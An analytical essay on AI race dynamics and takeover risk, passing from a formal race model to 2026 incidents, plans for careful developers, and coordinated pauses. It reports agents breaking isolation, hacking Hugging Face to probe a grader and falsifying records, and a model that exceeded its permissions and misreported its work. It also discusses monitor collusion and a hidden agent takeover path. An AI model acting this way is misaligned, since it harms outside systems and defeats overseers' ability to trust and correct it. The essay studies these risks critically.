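*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, the result is a disaster.

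A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1. In the model, the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

Suppose that there are n teams and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount, d, raises its chance of winning by d/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of d. The gain and the loss balance when

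s = µ / (e × n).

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose total safety. With two teams and µ = e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and half of races end in disaster. With five teams, the safety level falls to 0.2, and 80% of races end in disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

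| Teams | Enmity (e) | Teams know nothing | Each knows only its own capability | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **5** | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| **2** | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **5** | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Here extra teams and extra enmity always add to the danger. Surprisingly, so does knowledge of capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but its safety level only equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, e. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2.

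Extra teams can make the race safer if capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

### How well the model fits 2026

Safety work slows developers down, as the model assumes. OpenAI's new monitoring, for example, takes computing power away from other work. Developers also know more than they did in 2013, when Armstrong and colleagues thought teams were effectively ignorant of their own capability because nobody knew how hard AI was to build. Companies now test their models on shared benchmarks, although they keep their newest models private. In the model, that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. But secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements,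 so companies should not necessarily be more secretive.

The model's assumption of a single finish line fits AI development less well. No release so far has ended the race, and a company in third place can also cause a disaster, a possibility the model excludes. Whether being first will ever be decisive depends on how takeoff unfolds. Developers can also change their safety level during the race, as OpenAI and Anthropic did after their incidents in 2026.

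Every team in the model knows its own chance of causing a disaster. A real company that underestimates the danger would cut its precautions further than the formulas predict, and reducing competition wouldn't correct that mistake.

### Plan D and the effect of light rules

Plan D in *AI 2040*, in which development continues at full speed under light rules, is the policy form of this class.

Armstrong and colleagues don't consider regulation, but it is easy to add to their model. With two teams that know nothing, µ = 1 and e = 1, half of all races end in disaster. If a law makes both teams keep a safety level of at least 0.9, the chance of disaster falls to 10%. Each team still wins half the time, because both slow down equally.

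Suppose the law binds only one team, perhaps because the other is in another country. If the free team knows this and follows its own interest, it raises its safety level to 0.75, since it can now win with less risk. It wins 64% of the time, and the chance of disaster is about 20%. Even the bound team is better off than without the law, because it wins less often but much more safely. But if the free team stays at 0.5 because it doesn't believe in the danger, it wins 82% of the time and the chance of disaster is still 43%. Regulating one side therefore works much better if the other side takes the danger seriously.

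There is a reasonable case for keeping rules narrow. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak prefers limits on specific, measurable risks, partly because broad restrictions can concentrate power. He also thinks that releasing models widely has helped people understand their risks, whereas systems used only inside a company or government can fail unnoticed. This case against heavy-handed control doesn't excuse a company for neglecting safety. It could be compatible with a minimum standard for everyone, if regulators can measure safety well enough to enforce one.

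### One careless leader or several careless equals

In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris calls it quite plausible that a clear leader would be careless, and very likely that at least some companies would be careless if many were deploying powerful AI at once. He is more confident about the second case partly because it involves more companies. If each of five companies had an independent 30% chance of being careless, there would be an 83% chance that at least one of them was.

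The race model explains carelessness among evenly matched developers better than carelessness in a leader. A team with a large, known lead has little to gain from cutting its precautions, so a leader that cuts them anyway probably lacks the will or the competence to be careful. Weakening its rivals wouldn't change that. Regulators or its own staff would have to change its behaviour, or more careful companies would have to give it safety methods that are easy to adopt.

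When developers are evenly matched, a remedy has to cover all of them. If five careless developers each have an independent 20% chance of causing a takeover, the chance that at least one does is 67%. Making one of them perfectly safe lowers that only to 59%. A common standard or an agreement to slow down would reduce the risk much more. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest merging teams, which would leave fewer developers that could cause a takeover but could put a careless developer in the lead.

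A careful company might consider yielding to a leader, but one commenter on Shlegeris's essay found it hard to imagine a company doing so if it thought the leader irresponsible. The company might not even know it was behind, because its rival's best models are private. The commenter suggested finding ways for a developer to prove its lead without revealing how it got there, and combining these with enforceable promises to yield. These measures could end a race in favour of a careful leader, but yielding to a careless one would remove a competitor without making the leader any safer.

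### The Hugging Face attack

The 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic give some idea of how AI systems behave when supervision fails. The July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, is the most instructive because outside researchers studied the agents' own records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

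On July 7 OpenAI began running tens of thousands of AI agents on a benchmark of hacking tasks. It meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began in earnest on July 11. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. The agents had also broken into one of OpenAI's internal systems and a test system belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal.

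About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its safeguards against hacking switched off for the test.

The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and soon worked out the answers. They could have got full marks by submitting them, but they wrongly believed an automated grader would also check how they found the answers. Most attacked Hugging Face to learn more about the grader. An automated analysis found that motive in 97 of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, although the reviewers didn't have time to check its results closely.

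Agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. These doubts rarely stopped them. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher because it thought the email would be manipulative. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none tried to.

OpenAI set the period that the review covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The review's scope excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate and how training had produced the behaviour. The reviewers had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, although copies of it had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes and tended to adopt the perspective of the agents it was studying. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’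 behavior, reasoning*, criticised OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash, by law if necessary.

### Misalignment, poor safeguards or both

The harm required both misaligned agents and poor safeguards. On properly isolated machines, the same agents would probably still have tried to cheat, but they couldn't have attacked another company. Well-aligned agents on the poorly isolated machines could have stopped and reported that their tasks were impossible.

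OpenAI also had warnings. It has said that agents began using unauthorised message boards during training in May. On June 26 agents gained administrator access to an internal system, and on July 4 they caused an outage. OpenAI paused some tests, addressed the flaw behind the administrator access, and moved to a fresh copy of the system. It restarted the experiments on July 7, and by the next day agents were messaging each other again. A reader of Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) asked why OpenAI hadn't used machines with no connection to the internet or to each other.

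The test probably encouraged the behaviour. Impossible tasks give agents a reason to cheat, and an OpenAI researcher noted that developers had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. This helps explain the misalignment, but the agents still knowingly did something their developers didn't want. Commercial tasks can also be impossible, so a developer can't rely on better tests alone.

OpenAI is one of the better-graded companies, and it let outsiders examine its failure. A less careful developer could have similar incidents without anyone outside the company learning of them.

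### Cotra's argument for takeover

Four years before the attack, Cotra argued in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* that takeover is more likely than not under three assumptions. She treated two of them, racing and naive safety efforts, as a starting point for discussion and didn't claim they were true.

She assumes that companies race and don't stop before their models become able to defeat humanity. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Developers stopped some training while their models were still far too weak to do that, but none of these stops slowed frontier AI development as a whole, and leading companies have weakened their promises to pause.

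Cotra also assumes that training on many different tasks, with rewards based on human judgements and other measures of performance, will keep working as developers scale it up. Progress so far, including AI's growing share of the research at Anthropic, supports this assumption.

Her assumption about naive safety efforts is that a company works hard on everyday behaviour, such as preventing offensive answers, but takes only basic steps against takeover. This is less accurate for the leading companies. OpenAI and Anthropic do more, including letting outsiders review their work and testing whether agents can escape. Yet the Hugging Face attack happened because isolation, a basic precaution, failed. The assumption may fit lower-graded companies better.

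Cotra predicts from these assumptions that a capable system will come to understand how its developers train it, including the psychology of the people who judge its work. The July agents had some of this understanding. They read the benchmark's paper and reasoned in detail about the grader, but were wrong about how it worked.

She next argues that the system learns to look well behaved while cheating whenever it can get away with it, because people make predictable mistakes when they judge its work, so this earns more reward than honesty. The attack partly supports this. Agents knowingly broke the rules and tried to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied contained falsified entries. But these falsifications were small tests aimed at the grader, and agents seldom reasoned about deceiving humans.

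Some agents gave up their own chance of success to get information for the others, although many of them thought their score was already lost. A system that cared only about its own reward would have no reason to do this, so training seems to have also given the agents the aim of helping the group. That weakens the simplest version of Cotra's story, in which the system just maximises its own reward, but her conclusion doesn't depend on that version.

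In her final step, developers deploy many copies of the system and can no longer follow in detail what the copies do. Taking control then becomes the best strategy for almost any aim, including securing reward permanently. The attack provides no direct evidence for this step, because the agents wanted to pass a test and showed little interest in lasting control.

Cotra adds that if a takeover attempt failed, a naive company would punish the behaviour in training, and the system might learn to wait for a better opportunity. Developers' responses to smaller incidents therefore matter. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned fixes would reliably remove its causes. Such an investigation could take weeks or months.

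Cotra's 2022 story involves a single company, a single enormous training run and a very fast takeoff. She said at the time that she expected a slower and more complicated path, which would give people more chances to learn from earlier models, but she thought her main arguments would still apply.

### Barak's case that models aren't scheming

Barak published his account of "bounded misalignment" in July 2026, before the Hugging Face attack became public. In his view, current models fail at their tasks without secretly pursuing other goals, although they can already make long plans. One recent OpenAI model refuted an 80-year-old mathematical conjecture, and a summary of its reasoning filled 125 pages.

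If Barak is right, developers can use AI systems to monitor each other. A model doing a task and a model checking the work may both make mistakes, but they won't collude. If three monitors each independently miss 20% of failures, all three will miss fewer than 1% of them. But adding monitors doesn't help if they collude with the model they are watching.

One reply is that a failure can be closely related to the task and still be disastrous. A system told to maximise a company's profit might take power from its owners because power helps it do so. Conversely, a system with an unrelated goal might do excellent work for years because obedience serves that goal. How closely a model's behaviour matches its task is therefore an unreliable guide to how dangerous it is.

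The Hugging Face attack is a problem for Barak's argument because agents with different tasks worked together against their developers' wishes. But none had been told to monitor the others. When the reviewers instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to look for misbehaviour, it reported a lot, including by its own copies. The reviewers noticed no lies in its reports, though they weren't confident they would have caught any. So a model told to report misconduct may do so even when a model without that instruction keeps quiet. This fits Barak's narrower claim about monitoring, but developers can't assume agents will stay independent of each other when nobody is checking.

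In her 2026 post, Cotra draws a much more pessimistic conclusion from the attack. She feels that it is more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full takeover. She expects that within about six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. The group could weaken the company's monitoring and bring in newer models as they arrived. As staff handed over more of their work, the group could come to control the company, and eventually governments that depended on the company's systems.

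"More than halfway" is an impression, since nobody has a scale for measuring progress toward takeover. The later steps also take time and require people to keep trusting compromised systems. But the July agents had already cooperated on a large scale and learned to falsify records. They mostly lacked a reason to hide from humans for long.

### How likely, how fast and with how much warning

Most published estimates for conditions like these put the chance of takeover above one half. Cotra calls takeover more likely than not under her assumptions, Kokotajlo says the same of loss of control in a race, and Greenblatt estimates a 75% chance with almost no dedicated safety effort. These people know each other's work and share many premises, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent estimates. Barak's view suggests a lower number, but he doesn't give one for careless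 developers.

The estimates seem reasonable if alignment is hard and developers stay careless, but some developers won't. OpenAI stopped work and strengthened its safeguards after the attack, so a future can begin in this class and leave it before anything irreversible happens. Takeover is therefore less likely across all futures where developers start out careless than in those where they stay careless.

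A failure would probably come sooner in this class than in the others, since neither a pause nor developer caution slows development. If Kokotajlo's median date is right, AI research will be fully automated around the end of 2028. Individual incidents can escalate much faster than people can respond. On July 11, the share of active agents taking part in the Hugging Face attack rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours.

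Early warnings may be common in these scenarios, because developers who neglect safety will have more accidents while their systems are still weak. But these developers are also less likely to act on the warnings. The agents gained administrator access in June, fifteen days before the main attack, and OpenAI began a security investigation six days before the attack.

Later warnings could be rarer if developers punish only the misbehaviour they catch, because their systems may learn to hide it. Cotra fears that the July attack was the last clear warning people will get. Hugging Face was able to detect the intrusion and lock the agents out because they had entered its own systems. The takeover Cotra describes would start inside the developer, so no outside victim could raise the alarm.

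## No pause and careful developers

People who don't expect a pause often pin their hopes on a careful developer that builds dangerous AI before anyone else and uses its head start well. For that to work, five things have to be true:

1. A careful developer is in the lead.
2. Its lead is long enough for the safety work that remains.
3. It can tell when to stop building stronger systems.
4. It can turn the labour of its AI systems into alignment research.
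5. Its rivals don't catch up while it does so.

If each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, all five would be true about a third of the time. But a developer could still succeed if one premise were false. If alignment is easy, for example, a short lead or a late stop could be enough. Holden Karnofsky prefers the word "playbook" to "plan" because a plan works only if several unlikely steps all succeed, while each measure in a playbook lowers the risk a little even if the others go badly. He thinks the world has a real chance of avoiding takeover even if safety efforts hardly grow, but says this is no reason to relax.

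### Karnofsky's careful company

Karnofsky worked out what a careful leader might do by imagining a company called Magma, a name he took from Cotra. Magma expects to be able to build transformative AI within a year. It has six months to two years to prepare before anyone else is likely to deploy it.

Magma has to balance what Karnofsky calls action risk and inaction risk. Action risk is the risk that Magma goes ahead and its own systems turn out to be misaligned and take over. Inaction risk is the risk that Magma holds back and a less careful company deploys dangerous systems instead. Magma aims to build systems that are safe enough to use, then use them to make other companies' systems less dangerous.

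Safe systems, if deployed widely, could make it harder for misaligned systems of similar ability to cause trouble. They could also do alignment research that Magma shares with its competitors, help governments detect violations of an agreement, or suggest better strategies. Wide deployment works as a defense only while the safe systems and the people using them are together at least as powerful as the unsafe systems. Magma would therefore have to keep building stronger safe systems, using the time each generation provides to develop the next.

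Nobody knows how to reliably train a system to have the right values, so Magma also trains for narrower properties, such as honesty. If a system answered simple questions honestly, people could ask whether its plan would leave them safe, informed and free from manipulation, and reject many dangerous plans. But honesty is hard to train because people can reward only what looks honest to them. Magma also wants its systems to let people alter them or shut them down, and to work in ways that people can follow. Karnofsky expects every known method of training these properties to be imperfect, and would combine several. He concludes that the risk is serious but not inevitable.

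### The two endings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has two endings that diverge in autumn 2027. By then the leading AI company, a fictional American firm called OpenBrain, has a system called Agent-4 that is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is misaligned, but a Chinese rival is only a couple of months behind. A committee of company and government leaders has to choose between speed and caution.

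| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent-4** | OpenBrain keeps using it after extra training that removes the warning signs | OpenBrain restricts it, investigates, confirms that it is misaligned and shuts it down |
| **Its successors** | Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's own aims | OpenBrain returns to an older model and builds successors whose reasoning people can read |
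| **The lead** | OpenBrain protects it by continuing at full speed | The US government pools other companies' computing power to protect it |
| **Outcome** | AI systems gain people's trust, take control and wipe out humanity | Humans stay in control, but a small group holds enormous power |

At first the choice changes only how OpenBrain treats Agent-4. In the slowdown ending, the company cuts off the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to communicate, so they have to write to each other in English. Outside researchers join the investigation and catch Agent-4 lying. With that proof, the company's leaders are willing to give up their best system.

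In the race ending, the extra training hides the evidence of misalignment without fixing it, so OpenBrain has less reason to stop than before. Agent-4 needs only about two months to build Agent-5, a successor loyal to it. By the time Agent-5 is advising the government, humans have little chance of discovering the misalignment.

All five premises hold in the slowdown ending, and months of work are enough to solve the alignment problem. The AI Futures Project called this ending its best guess at how people might muddle through with a good deal of luck. It warned that the technical assumptions were optimistic and that it didn't endorse many of the characters' actions. thezvi compares the reset to a "hail mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football, and thinks the ending shows only that success is possible in theory.

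### Plan C, burning the lead

Plan C of *AI 2040* describes a leader that slows down without an agreement. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that in this plan, the United States is still racing China but regulates its companies and puts some guardrails in place. The rules can't slow development by more than a few months because the government isn't willing to let China win. In the short scenario his team wrote for this plan, the two countries negotiate first, but the talks fail because the United States won't let China verify U.S. compliance.

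The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* divides the leading company's task into four stages:

1. **Preparation.** AI is too weak to pose a major threat of takeover or to speed up safety work very much. This stage lasts until AI makes the labour that goes into AI research about three times as productive.
2. **Mitigation.** Systems may now scheme and could do serious harm if nobody restrained them, but they are also very useful for research. The company works on containing them and getting good safety work out of them.
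3. **The stop.** The company stops raising general capability and spends most of its lead on safety. Its rivals carry on.
4. **Handover.** The company lets its AI systems manage what follows, including building their successors, dealing with outside threats and making strategic decisions.

The company should normally stop making its systems more capable as soon as they could take over all this work if they were trustworthy. Stopping earlier would leave it with weaker research assistants. Continuing would add danger, and the company might gain little from smarter systems if it had to hold them back until humans understood their work.

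An unusually long lead would also let a company stop earlier. A company that can't control its systems up to the normal stopping point could stop early, but the roadmap suggests that it should probably accept some risk of losing control on the way there, to leave more time for making the handover safe.

Under Plan C, the company may have to hand itself over to AI without much confidence that the systems are trustworthy. The argument is that once AI systems can do all the relevant work, they can do it much faster than humans, so relying on humans would slow the company down while competitors caught up. If the systems are trustworthy enough to make each generation of successors more trustworthy and competent than the last, they will manage the rest better than humans could, but if they aren't, the handover itself puts untrustworthy AI in control.

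A company also has to keep some of its lead after the handover, because the AI systems will need time to work safely. With a six-month lead, it might have only four or five months for the stop. Plan C in Greenblatt's 2025 list assumes a lead of two to nine months and a quick handover that could be "janky".

The roadmap predicts that companies will do worse than this. It says they will build stronger systems too quickly and, because they want to keep humans involved, give up formal control too late. Humans would gradually become too slow to follow what was happening, so the company would hand over control in practice without ever deciding to. A deliberate handover would at least give the company a reason to check the systems first.

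A company that distrusts its AI could instead try to emulate human brains on computers, so that human minds can think as fast as AI. The roadmap estimates, with very low confidence, that this would take three to five years even with powerful AI and perhaps trillions of dollars, which is far longer than the lead in Plan C. The company could also stop, let rivals overtake it, and put everything into safety research for whoever ends up in front. According to the roadmap, which calls this "self-immolation", company leaders are quite unlikely to agree to it, but people will quite plausibly see it later as the obviously moral choice.

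### Is the leader careful?

Any company can use the first premise to present itself as the careful one. A reader of Karnofsky's essay worried that his support for "successful-but-careful" AI projects would give every AI project another justification for building stronger systems. Karnofsky acknowledges that until AI is dangerous enough to threaten humanity, a company can always argue that it should move fast now to have influence later.

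Karnofsky still thinks such a company could do a lot of good, even if it never got far ahead. It could pay for alignment research, develop practices that others copy, and give safety-minded people experience that they later use in government or at other companies. It would do little to speed up the race if it never released anything more advanced than its competitors already had. He also thinks people can roughly judge which companies are better than others. He disclosed a personal interest in the question, since his wife is Anthropic's president.

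A company that releases nothing more advanced than what is already available avoids speeding up the race, but it can't easily also be at the front when dangerous systems arrive. Amodei has chosen the front for Anthropic, arguing that its example has more influence there.

Which company leads at the decisive moment may also depend partly on luck. Epoch AI found that the leader on its capabilities index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. If three companies kept taking turns in the lead and only one was careful, the careful one might have about a one-in-three chance of being ahead at that moment.

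### Is the lead long enough?

The median stay at the top of Epoch's index was about seven weeks. That is within the roadmap's range of one to twelve months, but below the two-month minimum in Greenblatt's Plan C and far below the six months that Karnofsky gives Magma. In the earlier worked example, seven extra weeks would lower a careful developer's chance of failure by less than 3 percentage points, and six extra months by 7.5 points.

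The index is an imperfect measure of the leads that matter here. A company can be further ahead with models that it hasn't released, and a rival can overtake it on a combination of benchmarks while still behind at AI research. American companies also have longer leads over Chinese ones than over each other. But a company can use that longer lead to slow down only if its American rivals slow down too, perhaps because a law requires it.

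The first company whose AI does most of its research would speed up before the others, so its lead in capability might grow. That would give it more time for safety work only if its rivals couldn't match the acceleration, for instance because they had less computing power. Suppose the leader's research becomes three times as fast, and its rival's does too seven weeks later. The gap in capability is then much larger, but if the leader stops at some level, the rival still reaches that level seven weeks later.

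### Can the developer tell when to stop?

The reader who worried that every company would think itself careful also asked how a company would know when to stop. Karnofsky replied that people who constantly think about the risks should in theory be able to make a reasonable decision. He added that in practice a lot of work remained to make a pause more likely, including on safety standards.

*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* makes a related criticism of Google's approach, which adds stricter precautions once systems become capable enough. The approach depends on someone knowing what level of capability is dangerous and on tests revealing the dangerous abilities. Anthropic's past lapses in testing show that the second condition can't be taken for granted.

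One approach, described on Anthropic's alignment blog, is to audit a model for misalignment several times during training, using many methods in parallel. If researchers find signs of misalignment, they look for a likely cause, go back to an earlier point in training and try again. If attempts keep failing in the same way, they change plans and explain as well as they can why alignment doesn't seem tractable.

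The more often a company's attempts produce misaligned models, the less it can trust a model that finally passes its audit. Suppose the audit catches 80% of misaligned models and never rejects a good one. If half of all attempts produce a misaligned model, about 17% of the models that pass are misaligned. If 90% of attempts do, about 64% are. A company that has needed many attempts should therefore be more suspicious when a model passes, but by then it has used up much of its lead and badly wants to believe the model is aligned.

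OpenAI faced an easier decision of this kind in September 2026, when it cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws as FTC opens probe* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what work it had done.

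The faults were connected to what OpenAI was trying to improve. Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) explains that OpenAI designed GPT-6.1 Astra to work more independently and to keep going when it met an obstacle. In one test it tried to use a tool or service without proper permission. It was also more likely to give misleading accounts of what it had or hadn't done. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had respected more safety restrictions than GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra on some measures. A new model can evidently lose some of an earlier one's safety gains.

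OpenAI's decision is good evidence that a leading company can notice a problem and give up a product because of it. OpenAI announced the cancellation the day before its annual developer conference, when many developers were expecting major news. But it had many other products to sell, including GPT-6 Astra, released earlier in September, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna, released the week before the cancellation.

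Cancelling the release did not stop development either. Three days later, OpenAI resumed training its most capable models, which had been on hold since the September incident. Origo adds that OpenAI can train the cancelled model's base further and turn it into later models.

The faults were also detectable in tests. Under Plan C, the company would have to make the same decision about a system that could hide its faults. Withholding the system from customers wouldn't be enough, because the danger would begin when the company used it internally.

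### Can AI do the alignment research?

A few months of human work probably won't solve alignment, so a short lead helps much more if AI can do the research. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* says that for this to work, the AIs doing the research must be aligned, or people must be able to easily spot when they aren't, or people must supervise them well enough that it doesn't matter. It says the company must also give them enough computing power for alignment work, even though it could use that power to build stronger systems.

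The company needs trustworthy AI to find out how to make AI trustworthy, which is circular. The usual reply is that AI systems that do research at roughly human level may be much easier to align or contain than superintelligence, and they only have to help with the next step. Karnofsky thinks aligning such systems could be easy or fiendishly hard. He adds that AI can more easily continue a line of research that humans have already developed, so work done today could make later AI research more productive.

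In August 2026 Anthropic published a study of AI systems that try to do alignment research. The systems worked on ten target failures, as did 28 human researchers. The study tests the fourth premise more directly than general measures of research speed do, because it compares AI with people on alignment work itself.

But ten known failures are a small sample, and a favourable one, because researchers who choose the failures in advance can check whether a method removes them. The failures that matter most in a takeover are those nobody has identified, perhaps because the system is hiding them. AI systems could also outperform human researchers and still fail, if the problem is too hard for both in the time available. And today's systems are less able to sabotage such work undetected than the ones a company would rely on in Plan C, so good results now may not carry over.

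GPT-6.1 Astra illustrates the difficulty of using a research assistant that misreports what it has done. This is a nuisance when the assistant is writing software, but the software often fails visibly. In alignment research, a false report could lead a company to believe that a dangerous model was safe. People would have to check much of the work themselves, so the speed of the research would depend on how fast they could understand it.

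Kokotajlo's more hopeful estimate is also longer than Plan C allows. He finds it plausible that a billion honest AI researchers, each as good as a human and thinking a hundred times as fast, could solve alignment in "a few years". But he is describing what might happen during a decade-long slowdown, and a company using up its lead would have months and fewer AI researchers. Under Plan C, those researchers would only have to make the next systems trustworthy enough to take over the work. Whether that is a much smaller task than solving alignment is one of the main disagreements between the plan's supporters and critics.

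### Will rivals catch up?

Even a long lead can disappear quickly if someone steals the leader's model. Karnofsky thinks imperfect security could still make theft slow and unreliable, and a delay of a few months might be enough. A thief may also need the software and working methods around the model to get its full benefit.

If Chinese companies progress mainly by using leaked American models and methods, American companies lose less of their lead by slowing down, because the Chinese companies will slow down too. The roadmap suggests that American companies might then match the pace at which China would advance on its own. Kokotajlo likewise told 80,000 Hours that Chinese progress largely depends on American progress. If he is right, a lead over China lasts longer than a simple comparison of dates suggests, but this doesn't help against rivals in the same country.

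Other developers can still create risk after the leader has an aligned system. If alignment barely affects systems' speed or cost, the leader can give its methods to everyone, and most developers have little reason to refuse. If alignment makes systems much slower or more expensive, hurried competitors may ignore the methods and build dangerous systems. The leader's AI would then have to outpace them despite being slower or more expensive itself, persuade governments to regulate them, or stop them by sabotage.

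Sabotage and the more extreme forms of outracing could prevent an AI takeover while giving one company control over everyone else. A government that foresaw this might seize the company first, and a foreign government might attack it. The roadmap therefore gives high priority to using AI to buy time in other ways. The best use of a short lead may be to help bring about a pause, for instance by having AI design tools for verifying an international agreement or demonstrate the danger clearly enough for governments to want one.

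### How likely, how fast and with how much warning

Published estimates for this class vary widely. The roadmap describes takeover as arguably the most likely outcome. Greenblatt's Plan C is in the middle of a list whose risk estimates range from 7% to 75%. Karnofsky is more hopeful, partly because he thinks it plausible that the first human-level systems will be easy to align. A cautious leading developer should lower the risk compared with a careless race, but by less if a reckless rival is close behind.

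A failure would come almost as soon as in a careless race, because using up a seven-week lead delays it by at most seven weeks, unless the leader spends that time slowing everyone else down. Karnofsky thinks takeoff from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI might still take only months. He sees less danger if the early growth comes mainly from running more copies of human-level systems, because many familiar systems should be easier to align than a few that are much smarter than people.

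Careful developers are more likely to look for warnings and act on them, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. But some investigations take weeks or months, so a single serious one could use up a developer's typical lead over its rivals. The developer would then have to choose between acting on incomplete evidence and letting a rival go first. After a handover, people would learn of new dangers mainly from the AI systems in charge, so any warning that those systems are untrustworthy has to come before the handover.

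## A coordinated pause that holds

Under Plan C, a careful developer has only months for its hardest safety work because its rivals keep going. If the rivals slow down too, it can spend years on that work. These scenarios combine a pause across the whole frontier with developers and governments that use the time well. The two main designs are Plan A of *AI 2040*, in which AI keeps improving under a shared limit, and the Halt that Barnett and Scher favour, in which frontier development stops.

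### Plan A, step by step

The United States and China don't trust each other, so each side has to gain from the deal even if the other cheats whenever it can. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander explains how the two governments could make such a deal by tracking AI chips.

New chips are easy to track because only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. The two governments tell these companies to sell only to licensed customers, and both send inspectors to check. Existing chips are slightly harder to find. Most are in data centres the size of small cities, which are hard to hide, and the governments can trace many of the rest through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% could supply a secret project, which is one reason the plan doesn't rely on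 the deal lasting for many decades.

The chips then go to licensed data centres that both countries can inspect, with equipment that monitors what the chips are doing. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a crash programme could have this working in 6 to 18 months. Until then, inspectors could have the chips switched off and touch them to check that they are cold. That would be expensive, since the chips would earn nothing while they were off. In the scenario, AI development stops completely for about six months in 2029 while the countries install the monitoring. The initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

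Development then resumes. Existing companies, such as Anthropic and Alibaba, keep training models and selling access to them, but no model may exceed a shared limit on capability. Both governments raise the limit together and by the same amount. Companies must also publish how they train their models, including their alignment techniques, though customers' conversations stay private. Kokotajlo insisted on publication because he doesn't trust ordinary auditors, though some of his coauthors thought ordinary audits would probably be enough.

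Each country regulates its own companies, and the two governments argue over anything that alarms them. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo compares this to the Second World War, when American and Soviet staff coordinated constantly even though the Soviet Union was spying on the American atomic bomb project. He imagines hundreds of officials on each side in regular contact, which is a much closer relationship than just signing a treaty.

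In the mid-2030s, the limit reaches roughly the level of the best human experts and stops rising for the second time, though Kokotajlo puts this stop in the late 2030s. Millions or billions of copies of AI systems at that level then work on alignment and most of the economy's other problems. Plan A relies on containing them because nobody fully trusts them yet.

The first alignment task is to make AI trustworthy enough to do honest alignment research. After that, the world could put tens of billions of researcher-years into alignment. In the best case, the AI researchers would replace today's neural networks with a more mathematical kind of AI, which people could prove to be aligned or at least willing to accept correction. People would also have to decide what values the aligned systems should have and how far those systems should obey governments.

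If everyone is very certain the systems are aligned, perhaps around 2040, governments would give them final control over the most dangerous decisions. A president would still set policy, for example, but an AI would refuse an order to launch nuclear weapons as part of a coup. Building superintelligence would require even stronger evidence. Plan A's dates are flexible, and the pause can continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment.

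Life would still change quickly during the slowdown. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have jobs, and a dividend from AI profits supports everyone else. The countries limit economic growth to one doubling a year, partly to preserve the balance between them. If two countries started with equal economies and grew by 150% and 100% a year, the faster one's economy would be about nine times as large as the other's after a decade, and the slower country would have good reason to leave the deal.

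### The Off Switch and the Halt

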